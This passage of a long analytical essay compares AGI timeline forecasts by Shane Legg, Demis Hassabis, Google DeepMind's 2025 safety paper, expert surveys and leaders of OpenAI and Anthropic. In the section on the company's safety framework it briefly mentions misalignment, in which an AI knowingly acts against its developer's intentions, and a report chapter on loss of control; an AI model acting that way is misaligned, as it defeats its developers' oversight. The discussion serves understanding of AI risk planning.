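The comparison explains why he found language models encouraging, but it makes the remaining work sound easier than it is. Solomonoff's predictor would learn from very little data, while language models need trillions of tokens. It would also predict the results of an agent's own actions. A model trained on text predicts what people tend to write, which is only indirect evidence of what its own actions would do. AIXI can search every possible future only because it has unlimited computing power.

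Developers have since taken part of that step. In early 2024 Hassabis said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that large models were necessary for AGI but probably insufficient, and that his company was working on adding planning methods like AlphaZero's on top of them. Reasoning models, which spread through the industry from late 2024, are trained partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that reach a correct answer more likely. Checking the answer provides the reward, as the final score does in Go. Most of these models don't use an explicit search tree like AlphaZero's, so developers have adopted its use of reward more clearly than its use of search.

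The combination resembles the original AlphaGo, which imitated human players before improving by playing against itself. It also partly supports both sides of the 2021 dispute. Training on text gave the models a start that might have taken extremely long to reach through reward alone. Reward then helped them go beyond imitation, as Silver and colleagues thought it would have to.

The problems that DeepMind considers unsolved have changed little since 2017, when Hassabis and colleagues reviewed brain-inspired work on several abilities that AI lacked. In January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz what AI still lacked.

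| Ability | DeepMind's work by 2017 | Hassabis in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new tasks without forgetting old ones | A method that slows changes to the connections most important for earlier tasks | Continual learning "has not been cracked yet" |
| Memory for particular events | Agents that store experiences and reuse the actions that worked in similar situations | Needs better memory that keeps only what is important |
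| Planning with an internal model of the world | Search in Go, and networks that predict how simple objects move | Plans on only one time scale; video models are a step towards a world model |
| Applying knowledge to new situations | Networks that reuse skills from one game in another | Not among the gaps he listed |

The last row is a success for scaling. Large models can use an example in their instructions straight away, which Legg described to Patel as very rapid learning. He compared the temporary store that holds such examples to human working memory, and a model's parameters to the cortex, which learns slowly. Models had nothing in between that worked like the hippocampus. He expected a new architecture to solve this, because remembering a name after hearing it once and learning general patterns over years are different problems.

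This is almost the same division between fast and slow memory that Hassabis and colleagues had used to explain the Atari agent. The neuroscience is therefore now used mainly to describe what large models lack. It has a weaker record as a source of solutions. By 2017 DeepMind had methods for continual learning and event memory that worked in games, but neither had solved the problem in large models by 2026.

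### Whether scaling is enough

Under Hassabis, Google DeepMind treated scaling as necessary but probably not sufficient for AGI. At the end of 2025, he told Fry in a podcast transcribed by Versolexis that the laboratory split its effort equally between scaling and innovation, and that he expected AGI to need both. According to TeamDay's summary, he expected one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer. The following month, he told Kantrowitz he was sure that large foundation models would be a key component of AGI, and that the only debate was whether they would be the sole component.

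In his April interview with Stebbings, he was less sure that anything was missing and denied that the gains from scaling had levelled off, according to Versolexis's transcript. He also pointed out that testing new ideas takes computing power too, because an algorithm that works in a small experiment may fail in a full-sized model. A laboratory with enough chips therefore doesn't really have to choose between scaling and invention, though the two compete for those chips.

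Hassabis held these views as chief executive. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that he was giving up that role and that Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, was leaving to start a company with several colleagues. The people who now allocate the laboratory's resources may choose a different balance.

If AGI needs another idea as important as the transformer, Hassabis's October forecast of two to three years leaves little time for it. GPT-3 came almost three years after the transformer's publication, and ChatGPT more than five. Laboratories now have far more money and can test ideas faster, so the next idea could spread more quickly. It may also already exist in an unpublished project. But a forecast of 2028 or 2029 requires faster adoption, a breakthrough that already exists, or a good chance that none is needed.

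### The route and the date

In 2009 Legg expected human-level AI to be a reinforcement learner designed like the brain, with a learned model in place of the cortex. Developers instead built a text predictor first and added reinforcement learning later, but Legg kept his date of 2028. The date may never have depended on the reasons he gave for it, and he might have argued for it whichever technology had succeeded.

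A good reply is that his original reasons, by his own account, were the growth of computing power and data, neither of which requires a particular algorithm. Similarly, an engineer in about 1910 could have predicted from how fast engines were improving that someone would fly across the Atlantic within ten years, without knowing whether it would be in an aeroplane or an airship (both made the crossing in 1919).

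The record mostly supports this reply, since he chose 2025 before he studied neuroscience. But the part of the argument about data, which fits language models best, relies on his memory.

The reasons in his reply also support only a less precise forecast than the one he gave. Growing computing power and data can explain why he expected important progress in the 2020s, and he was right about that. But they don't show how long it takes to get from a model like GPT-3 to AGI. Someone looking at the same trends could have estimated five years for that stage, or thirty.

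Hassabis's forecast for human-level AI moved from many decades away in 2015 to possibly within a decade in 2023, after language models had succeeded. A forecast that depends on the method should move when the method changes, but this means he can't use Legg's defence for the 20-year mission. If he had relied only on the growth of computing power and data, the success of one method should have changed his date much less.

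## Google DeepMind's planning assumption of powerful AI by 2030

Legg and Hassabis give their dates as individuals. Google DeepMind came closest to giving its own in an April 2025 safety paper with 30 authors, including Legg. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how the company meant to stop AI from doing harm serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. Shah, Irpan and colleagues needed some view of when such AI might exist to plan for it, and wrote that they were "highly uncertain" but found it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030.

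Google DeepMind planned for "Exceptional AGI", Level 4 on the company's grid, which means matching the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This is far above Legg's minimal AGI and closer to his full AGI. Legg put his name to the plan for 2030 although his own rough range for a similar system starts in 2031. The two positions are consistent because people often prepare for things they don't expect to happen.

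### Planning for a date and predicting it

A planning assumption is a set of conditions an organisation intends to be ready for, not a forecast of how likely they are. Whether preparing makes sense depends on both that likelihood and how much harm being unprepared would do.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a company can spend $5 million now on safeguards. If powerful AI arrives by 2030, the damage will be $200 million without safeguards and $80 million with them. If it arrives later, there is no damage by 2030 and the $5 million is wasted.

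| Chance of powerful AI by 2030 | Expected cost without safeguards | Expected cost with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4 million | $6.6 million |
| 10% | $20 million | $13 million |
| 20% | $40 million | $21 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $45 million |

At a 10 percent chance, preparing saves the company $7 million on average, even though it will waste the $5 million nine times out of ten. Preparing breaks even at a chance of about 4 percent ($5 million divided by the $120 million that the safeguards would save). The company should prepare at any chance above that, whether 10 percent or 50 percent, so an outsider who sees it preparing learns only that it puts the chance above about 4 percent.

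Clark (2025) covered the paper in the newsletter *Import AI 407* under the headline "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030", which presents an assumption as a prediction. Shah and colleagues gave no probability for 2030, and their word "plausible" could equally mean 10 percent or 50 percent.

This kind of reasoning can justify too much, because even a tiny chance of harm seems to call for action if the possible damage is large enough. Shah and colleagues limited it by pointing out that early precautions rest on little evidence and may be unnecessary or even harmful. They therefore put off addressing risks that depend on abilities nobody can yet foresee, such as those of a superintelligence.

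Shah and colleagues also chose what they called an "anytime" approach, made up mainly of safeguards that a company could quickly add to its existing way of building models. The plan therefore leaves out slower research, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI, though they thought such research was still worth funding. If Exceptional AGI arrives in 2045, the company may most regret not having started that research in 2025.

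### The case for continuing with current methods

Of the plan's five assumptions, the one that most supports 2030 as a plausible date is that developers will keep using what Shah and colleagues call the current paradigm: large amounts of computing power and data, learning and search to make use of them, and better algorithms. They looked five years ahead, to 2030, partly because that was as far as they could make reasonably informed estimates of these inputs.

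Between 2010 and 2024, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, faster than genome sequencing at its peak (3.3-fold a year). Shah and colleagues relied on a 2024 study by Sevilla and others, who examined whether electricity, chips, data or delays inside the networks would end this growth. They concluded that a training run in 2030 could use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. Better algorithms were also halving the computation needed for a given result about every eight months. If both trends last five years, together they would have the same effect as multiplying computation by about 185,000 (4⁵ × 2^7.5).

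That is an enormous increase in inputs, but nobody knows how much Exceptional AGI requires. Shah and colleagues claimed only that it would be surprising if the extra inputs brought no meaningful gains in ability. Companies also had to be willing to pay hundreds of billions of dollars, and so far they have been. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Alphabet alone planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

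The assumption could also fail if a different approach replaced the current one. Shah and colleagues thought this unlikely because companies had already bought hardware and trained workers for current methods, and no alternative was close to matching their progress. They acknowledged that rising costs would make a cheaper alternative more attractive. Their definition of the current approach is broad enough to cover both AlphaGo and large language models, and the one or two breakthroughs that Hassabis thought might be missing could well fit within it. The assumption is therefore easier to satisfy than it first appears.

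The consequences of a wrong assumption also depend on how it is wrong. If current methods stop improving, the plan becomes much less useful, but also less necessary, because dangerous systems will take longer to arrive. If a new approach replaces current methods, many of the planned safeguards may not work on it. Even someone who doubts that current methods will lead to AGI has some reason to prepare for the possibility that they will.

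A related assumption is that AI won't stop improving once it matches the best people. Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players. The best program's rating in 2024 was 3643, while Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2882. With that gap, the program should take 98.8 percent of the points. Shah and colleagues also noted that AI systems were becoming more general, so they expected superhuman ability to spread to more tasks. They had looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at human level and found none, though they admitted this evidence was somewhat anecdotal.

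One possible limit is that a model that only imitates human writing may have trouble going far beyond what people have written. AlphaZero avoided this limit by learning from its own games instead of imitating people, but the limit might still slow progress in fields where results are hard to check.

### Why the date stayed open

Shah and colleagues listed their uncertainty about timing as a separate assumption and supported it with the range of published forecasts. The statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1970 that an intelligent machine would arrive in 1993, give or take ten years. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared the growth of computing power with estimates of how much the brain uses and got a median of 2052 for AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. Two years later Cotra moved the median to 2040 and gave a 15 percent chance by 2030. In the example above, preparing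 is already worthwhile at about that probability.

Their main example of support for an early date is weaker. By October 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029 at 80 percent, up from 26 percent in May 2020. In that test, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece, and the machine passes if it fools at least two judges. Passing would be impressive, but a machine could do it without being in the top 1 percent of lawyers, programmers or chemists.

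They also gave examples of experts whose predictions were far too pessimistic or far too optimistic. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that made it possible. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. These examples are good reasons not to name a date, but they don't make 2030 any more likely than 2060. The case for planning around 2030 depends on growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms.

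### Sudden in time, gradual in steps

If AI can do AI research, better AI could produce better AI, faster and faster. Shah and colleagues thought this plausible enough to plan for, and based part of their case on an economic model of research:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is the research effort, and θ sets the overall pace. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort grows in proportion to A, because more efficient software gets more work out of the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth speeds up if r, which is λ divided by β, is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

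Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the one before, and the model predicts infinitely many doublings in under eight years. That is impossible, so the model must break down at some point, but efficiency could double many times first. If r is 0.83, each doubling takes about 12 percent longer than the last.

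The figure of 0.83 is an estimate for computer chess from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues. Its standard error is 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1. In computer vision, reinforcement learning and two other areas with poorer data, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Shah and colleagues concluded that runaway growth was possible, which is about as much as these figures can support. They also noted that the model makes growth look too fast by ignoring the computing power that experiments need, and too slow by assuming that nobody adds more chips.

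Economists were just as divided. William Nordhaus estimated that economic growth of 20 percent a year was at least a century away. Tom Davidson's model gave a median estimate of three years for AI to go from being able to automate 20 percent of human cognitive work, by economic value, to nearly all of it.

The last assumption of Shah and colleagues is that progress is roughly continuous relative to inputs such as computing power, data and research effort. Progress can still accelerate over time without skipping intermediate levels of ability. If they are right, a company will see weaker versions of a dangerous ability before the full version, though it may have only weeks to respond. They therefore expected AI to do a growing share of the safety work as well.

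The evidence for continuity in overall ability is fairly good. One study they cited predicted average scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points for models with ten times the computing power. Scores on single tasks are more erratic, partly because of how researchers measure them. If researchers count only fully solved problems, smooth improvement can look like a leap. Suppose a model must get ten separate steps right to solve a problem. If its success rate on each step rises from 80 to 95 percent, its success rate on the whole problem rises from 11 to 60 percent.

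Shah and colleagues conceded that this doesn't remove the worry, since partial progress on a problem is often not enough. A hacker who completes nine of ten steps, for example, has not broken in. They therefore allowed for some jumps, as long as they were not too big, too frequent or spread across too many abilities at once.

The best score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games rose about eightfold between July and September 2026, which is a difficult case for this assumption. The rise was sudden in calendar time, but outsiders can't tell whether it was also sudden relative to inputs without knowing how much more computing power and research went into the newer model. The games are also only one kind of task, and Shah and colleagues were mainly concerned with jumps across many kinds.

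### What the company has done

Google DeepMind was making such preparations before the paper appeared. Its Frontier Safety Framework is a set of rules for testing whether a new model has dangerous abilities and for adding protections if it does. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company released the first version in May 2024 and updated it in February and September 2025. By November 2025 it covered four areas:

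- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cybersecurity;
- AI's ability to do machine-learning research;
- harmful manipulation of people.

It also included what Google called an exploratory approach to misalignment, in which AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Only the September 2025 update came after the paper. Eleven months after Google described that approach as exploratory, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included a full chapter on loss of control and a separate assessment of how far AI was speeding up AI research.

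Other steps focused on society more than on particular models. The company hired an economist to study the economy after AGI. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led body to test the most capable models and set standards for them, and in September the company launched the DeepMind Institute.

These steps fit the assumption that powerful AI might arrive by 2030, but they are weak evidence of how likely the company thinks that is. An economist and an institute cost almost nothing next to Alphabet's spending on infrastructure, and they would be useful even if AGI came in 2040. They may also help the company's reputation and its influence on future laws. Stronger evidence would be an expensive step that made sense only if AGI came soon, such as giving up a profitable product to free staff for safety work. The infrastructure is expensive, but Alphabet can use it to serve ordinary customers whether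 or not AGI arrives.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Eighteen months after the paper, in its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google addressed the feedback loop that Shah and colleagues had thought plausible. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the research with humans still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

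The index held steady even though the use of AI had grown quickly. The News International reported that AI wrote over 75 percent of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with about 75 percent AI involvement (presumably at least 75 percent) had risen from roughly 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. About 88 percent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

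These figures are easy to confuse with a similar one for all of Google, which covers products such as Search and Maps as well as AI research. Sundar Pichai said in April that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

AI can write most of the code without making research much faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 30 to write code, 50 to run experiments and 20 to decide what to try and interpret the results. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, the project still takes 76 days. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 70. Shah and colleagues had noted this problem in the economic model, which leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

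The laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account in a Financial Times interview on 29 November. According to The News International, he said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and faster releases. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, wrote that AI now helps researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find faults. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reported that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

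Both statements can be true. The October report was about the speed of the whole process, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about what contributed to it. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. AI can then be a major factor in the laboratory's progress even if that progress is no faster than before. According to Faisal, Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that AI was running the process by itself.

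The timing may also explain part of the difference. Code that AI wrote in September would help build later models, so an October report could have missed an acceleration that had only just begun. But the interview came only a few weeks after the report, and the releases Kavukcuoglu was explaining are weak evidence of acceleration. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal describes them as variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they weren't four successive generations of research.

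They are harder to reconcile on the reasons for the gains. The company credited computing power and organisational investment for Argon, the first of the four, but Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for the laboratory's recent progress in general. He may have been thinking of the later models, or counting AI's help as part of the organisational investment. The accounts of the interview also paraphrase him loosely. The News International calls self-improvement a "major factor", while Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*, calls it a "significant" one.

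Each statement also suited its setting. A safety report is more reassuring if AI research isn't getting ahead of the researchers. Kavukcuoglu had good reason to tell a financial newspaper that the laboratory was now moving fast, because it had recently been months late with a flagship model. The October finding is still the better evidence because it rests on an index the company tracked over time, while Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for how much AI had helped.

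Outside experts disagree about what such evidence means. Toner, Beers and colleagues wrote in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop about automating AI research, that some observers see the growing use of AI in laboratories as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The October report fits the second view better but doesn't rule out the first. In the project above, AI could speed up coding for years with little effect on the total time, then cut that time sharply once it could also choose which experiments were worth running.

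The lack of acceleration doesn't make 2030 implausible either, because Shah and colleagues based that date mainly on existing trends continuing, and the index suggests that they have. Steady progress is harder to reconcile with Hassabis's decision to shorten his forecast that same October, because it would bring his expected date forward only if he had expected a slowdown or had underestimated how far AI had already come.

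## How the forecasts compare with surveys and other laboratories

Between 2009 and 2013, when Legg first put his forecast of 2028 in writing, several researchers polled experts on when human-level AI would arrive. The polls were small, and many respondents had come to a conference because the subject interested them. But in most of the polls, respondents were asked for the years by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, as Legg was in his 2011 interview.

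### Legg among the experts of his time

Twenty-one people answered a questionnaire at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for AGI researchers. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance that a machine would pass a Turing test. The median was 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam and 2045 for doing Nobel-level research, so the dates varied by 15 years depending on the milestone. Asking respondents to imagine $100 billion in funding changed their dates by only a few years.

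Sandberg and Bostrom polled attendees at a conference in Oxford in January 2011 and got 35 replies (*Machine Intelligence Survey*, 2011). They asked when "human-level machine intelligence" would arrive, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The median date for a 50 percent chance was 2050. The median date for a 10 percent chance was 2028, according to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*. A few months later, Legg gave a 50 percent chance by 2028. At least three-quarters of the survey's participants chose 2040 or later as the date for a 50 percent chance.

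Alexander Kruel got earlier dates when he interviewed researchers about the risks of AI in 2011 and 2012. Legg's 2011 interview was one of these. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists 37 participants, with a median date of 2035 for a 50% chance of human-level AI.

Müller and Bostrom ran the largest of these surveys in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answer was 2040 among participants in two AGI conferences, 2048 among those from a philosophy conference, and 2050 among both members of a Greek AI association and the most-cited authors in AI.

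| Who answered | Number | Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | 1 | Human-level AI | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| AGI-09 conference | 21 | Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 | Human-level AI | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviews | 37 | Human-level AI | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 | Most professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
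| Most-cited AI authors, 2013 | 29 | Most professions | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The often-quoted overall result of Müller and Bostrom's polls is 2040, but 42 percent of the answers came from participants in the AGI conferences. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that this group might be predisposed to expect an early arrival and had also been the most likely to reply. The figure of 2050 is therefore a better guide to the views of AI researchers in general, although it comes from only 29 people.

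Legg's date was earlier than the median of every group, including the AGI researchers. But in August 2011 his former employer Ben Goertzel and the writer James Barrat polled 60 people at another AGI conference, and nearly half expected AGI before 2030, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. The poll was short and drew complaints about its structure. Even so, it suggests that forecasts as early as 2028 were fairly common among AGI researchers but rare among other AI researchers.

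Legg differed from the survey respondents more in his confidence than in his date. He gave a 90 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050, while the most-cited authors gave it 50 percent. No group's median date for a 90 percent chance was earlier than 2065. Carl Shulman had objected in 2009 that Legg's forecast was too narrow, and these polls support his objection, since even people who shared Legg's interests allowed for a much longer wait.

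### What machine-learning researchers have expected since 2016

Later surveys reached many more people and set a harder milestone. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and Grace repeated the survey with other colleagues in 2022 and 2023. They asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much harder milestone than Legg's minimal AGI, because it includes physical work and allows no exceptions. A separate group of respondents answered a similar question about every occupation.

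| Survey | Respondents | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The surveys' forecast date for AI to do all tasks hardly changed from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys, so most of the change from 2016 to 2023 looks like a response to language models, as does the change in Hassabis's forecast between 2015 and 2023.

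The steadiness before 2022 could mean that individual researchers kept their dates, as Legg did, or that their changes cancelled out. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed people in 2019 who had also answered in 2016, and matched 49 of them. Their forecast as a group moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, but it is a reminder that researchers may change their forecasts even when the overall median stays steady. A new sample in the same study gave 2060 for an easier milestone, machines that do over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them.

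The forecast years depend heavily on how researchers ask. In Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years from 2023. Others gave the chance for fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do every job 69 years later than every task, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have pictured people still working in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought about the questions very carefully.

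The survey behind the 2047 figure ran in October 2023, the month Patel's interview with Legg came out. Legg gave even odds for a date about five years away, while the researchers' date was 24 years away. In 2011, he had expected to wait 17 years and the Oxford participants 39. His expected wait had therefore gone from a little under half of the survey participants' to about a fifth. Part of this change is due to the harder milestone, but it's difficult to argue that the research community as a whole had come to agree with his date.

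These surveys also don't show what researchers think now. In July 2025, Katja Grace commented under AlexChalk's post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from 2024 should be out soon. In April 2026, the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still cited the 2047 forecast.

### The expert panel of 2026

A more recent comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than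 five times as much as a person.

Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The assumption matters, because the median expert gave it only an 80 percent chance. Experts also put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065, again on that assumption. If one person held all these median views, the full forecast would be:

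- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The even-odds date is therefore in the late 2050s, not 2050. But the institute asked when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI existed, which could be some years after a system first qualified.

The panel's milestone is more demanding than Legg's minimal AGI and closer to his full AGI, for which he gives a rough range of 2031 to 2034. His forecast and the panel's therefore differ widely even for similar milestones. The gap is just as large for Hassabis, who named 2030 for a still more demanding standard in the month the survey closed.

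The panel has been too cautious about some shorter-term questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that forecast gives about 6 percent by the end of 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November of that year.

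Software is another example. When the 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete, with 80 percent reliability, tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half. The median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By 8 May, before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours.

These misses are a reason to think that 2050 is too late, but they concern mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easiest. They are weaker evidence of how soon AI will match the best managers or lawyers. Researchers can also predict dates that are too early. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey.

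Who is surveyed matters at least as much as these errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes volunteers, many of whom were junior AI professionals worried about AI's dangers. Half of the volunteers expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. A reader who wants support for an early date can find a group that expects one, just as Legg could have in 2011.

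### OpenAI and Anthropic

The leaders of rival laboratories gave dates much closer to those of DeepMind's founders. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI, could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. He was firmer at Davos in 2025, where he said AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

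Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has been vaguer. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that superintelligence was possible within a few thousand days, though it might take longer. Two to four thousand days from then would be 2030 to 2035. By September 2026 he was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Hermes's blog post *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (2026).

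A few days later, on 3 September, his own company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left users to decide whether the model qualified.

| Speaker and date | Milestone | Implied year | Movement since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | Better than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | Up to a year later |
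| Amodei, January 2026 | Better than people at everything | 2027 to early 2028, "maybe a little longer" | – |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | 2030 to 2035 | Dismissed the term AGI in 2026 |
| Brockman, September 2026 | AGI, without a fixed test | 2026 | – |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | All human cognitive abilities, plus robotics | 2031 to 2036 | 2028 to 2029 by October |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI | 2028 | Same year, for minimal AGI |

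Brockman's remark is the hardest to compare with the others. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) set it beside the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He pointed out that AGI no longer triggered terms in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) also reported that the company wasn't officially calling the model AGI.

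The remark is real, but it is a personal opinion about an existing model, given at its launch, and it doesn't show that Legg's date was too late. Legg and Brockman disagreed about what to call the same system, and Legg at least had a published test that someone could apply.

### Hassabis and Amodei at Davos

The differences between Hassabis and Amodei are more informative, because the two discussed them on stage in January 2026. Amodei expected AI to be better than people at everything in perhaps one to two years. Hassabis still gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade, and later in the conversation gave his timeline as five to ten years, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

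Amodei's argument starts with engineers at Anthropic, some of whom had stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might do most or all of a software engineer's job within six to twelve months. Companies would then use models that were good at coding and AI research to build the next generation faster, and that generation would speed up the one after it. He accepted that AI couldn't speed up everything, since making chips and training models take time. That could stretch the process to a few years, but he found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

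Hassabis agreed that this could work in coding and mathematics. But in messier fields, he said, AI might not be able to improve itself without human help until it was already AGI. If he is right, self-improvement can't be the main way to reach AGI in those fields. Robots, which he counted as part of AGI, would also slow each round of improvement, because people have to build them and test them in the real world.

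Their definitions explain part of the gap. Beddoes summarised Amodei's standard as a model that could do everything a person could do, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. That is about as demanding as the cognitive part of Hassabis's standard, but it doesn't obviously require robots. When Beddoes asked Hassabis only about cognitive abilities, his answer implied even odds by 2030. On that milestone the two men were roughly two or three years apart, compared with four to eight years in the ranges they gave on stage.

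Amodei thought their remaining disagreement about timelines came from how fast each expected AI to close the feedback loop on coding.

Google DeepMind later reported, in October, that it had found no significant acceleration of its research, while METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Amodei may have been generalising from a company where AI was already speeding up research, and Hassabis from one where it wasn't yet.

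Hassabis's October forecast closed most of the gap with Amodei's. Hassabis's two to three years means October 2028 to October 2029, while Amodei's January range was January 2027 to January 2028. Hassabis's range now starts and ends 21 months after Amodei's. In January it started four years later and ended eight years later. The gap narrowed almost entirely because Hassabis moved his forecast earlier, although Amodei's had also moved later by up to a year since 2025. The ranges still don't overlap, but Amodei's "maybe a little longer" could easily cover the nine months between them.

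Hassabis hasn't said which of his Davos objections he dropped, and two to three years is very little time to resolve all of them. He may now expect the loop to close sooner, which would bring him close to Amodei's view. Or he may no longer include robots in the milestone, in which case his forecast changed partly because the definition did.

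## Why one date held and the other moved

Legg may have kept his forecast of 2028 because he reasoned from a sound trend, or because people tend to stay close to a date they have published. His forecast may also seem more remarkable than it is, because people forget forecasters whose dates have already proved wrong. Hassabis may have moved his dates because AI improved, or because he had different audiences to persuade. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each predicts something different about the record.

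### Counting the brain's operations

Legg credits his date to Kurzweil, who used a method that the roboticist Hans Moravec had also worked out in detail. Both men estimated how many calculations a brain does per second, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to predict when a cheap machine would do as many.

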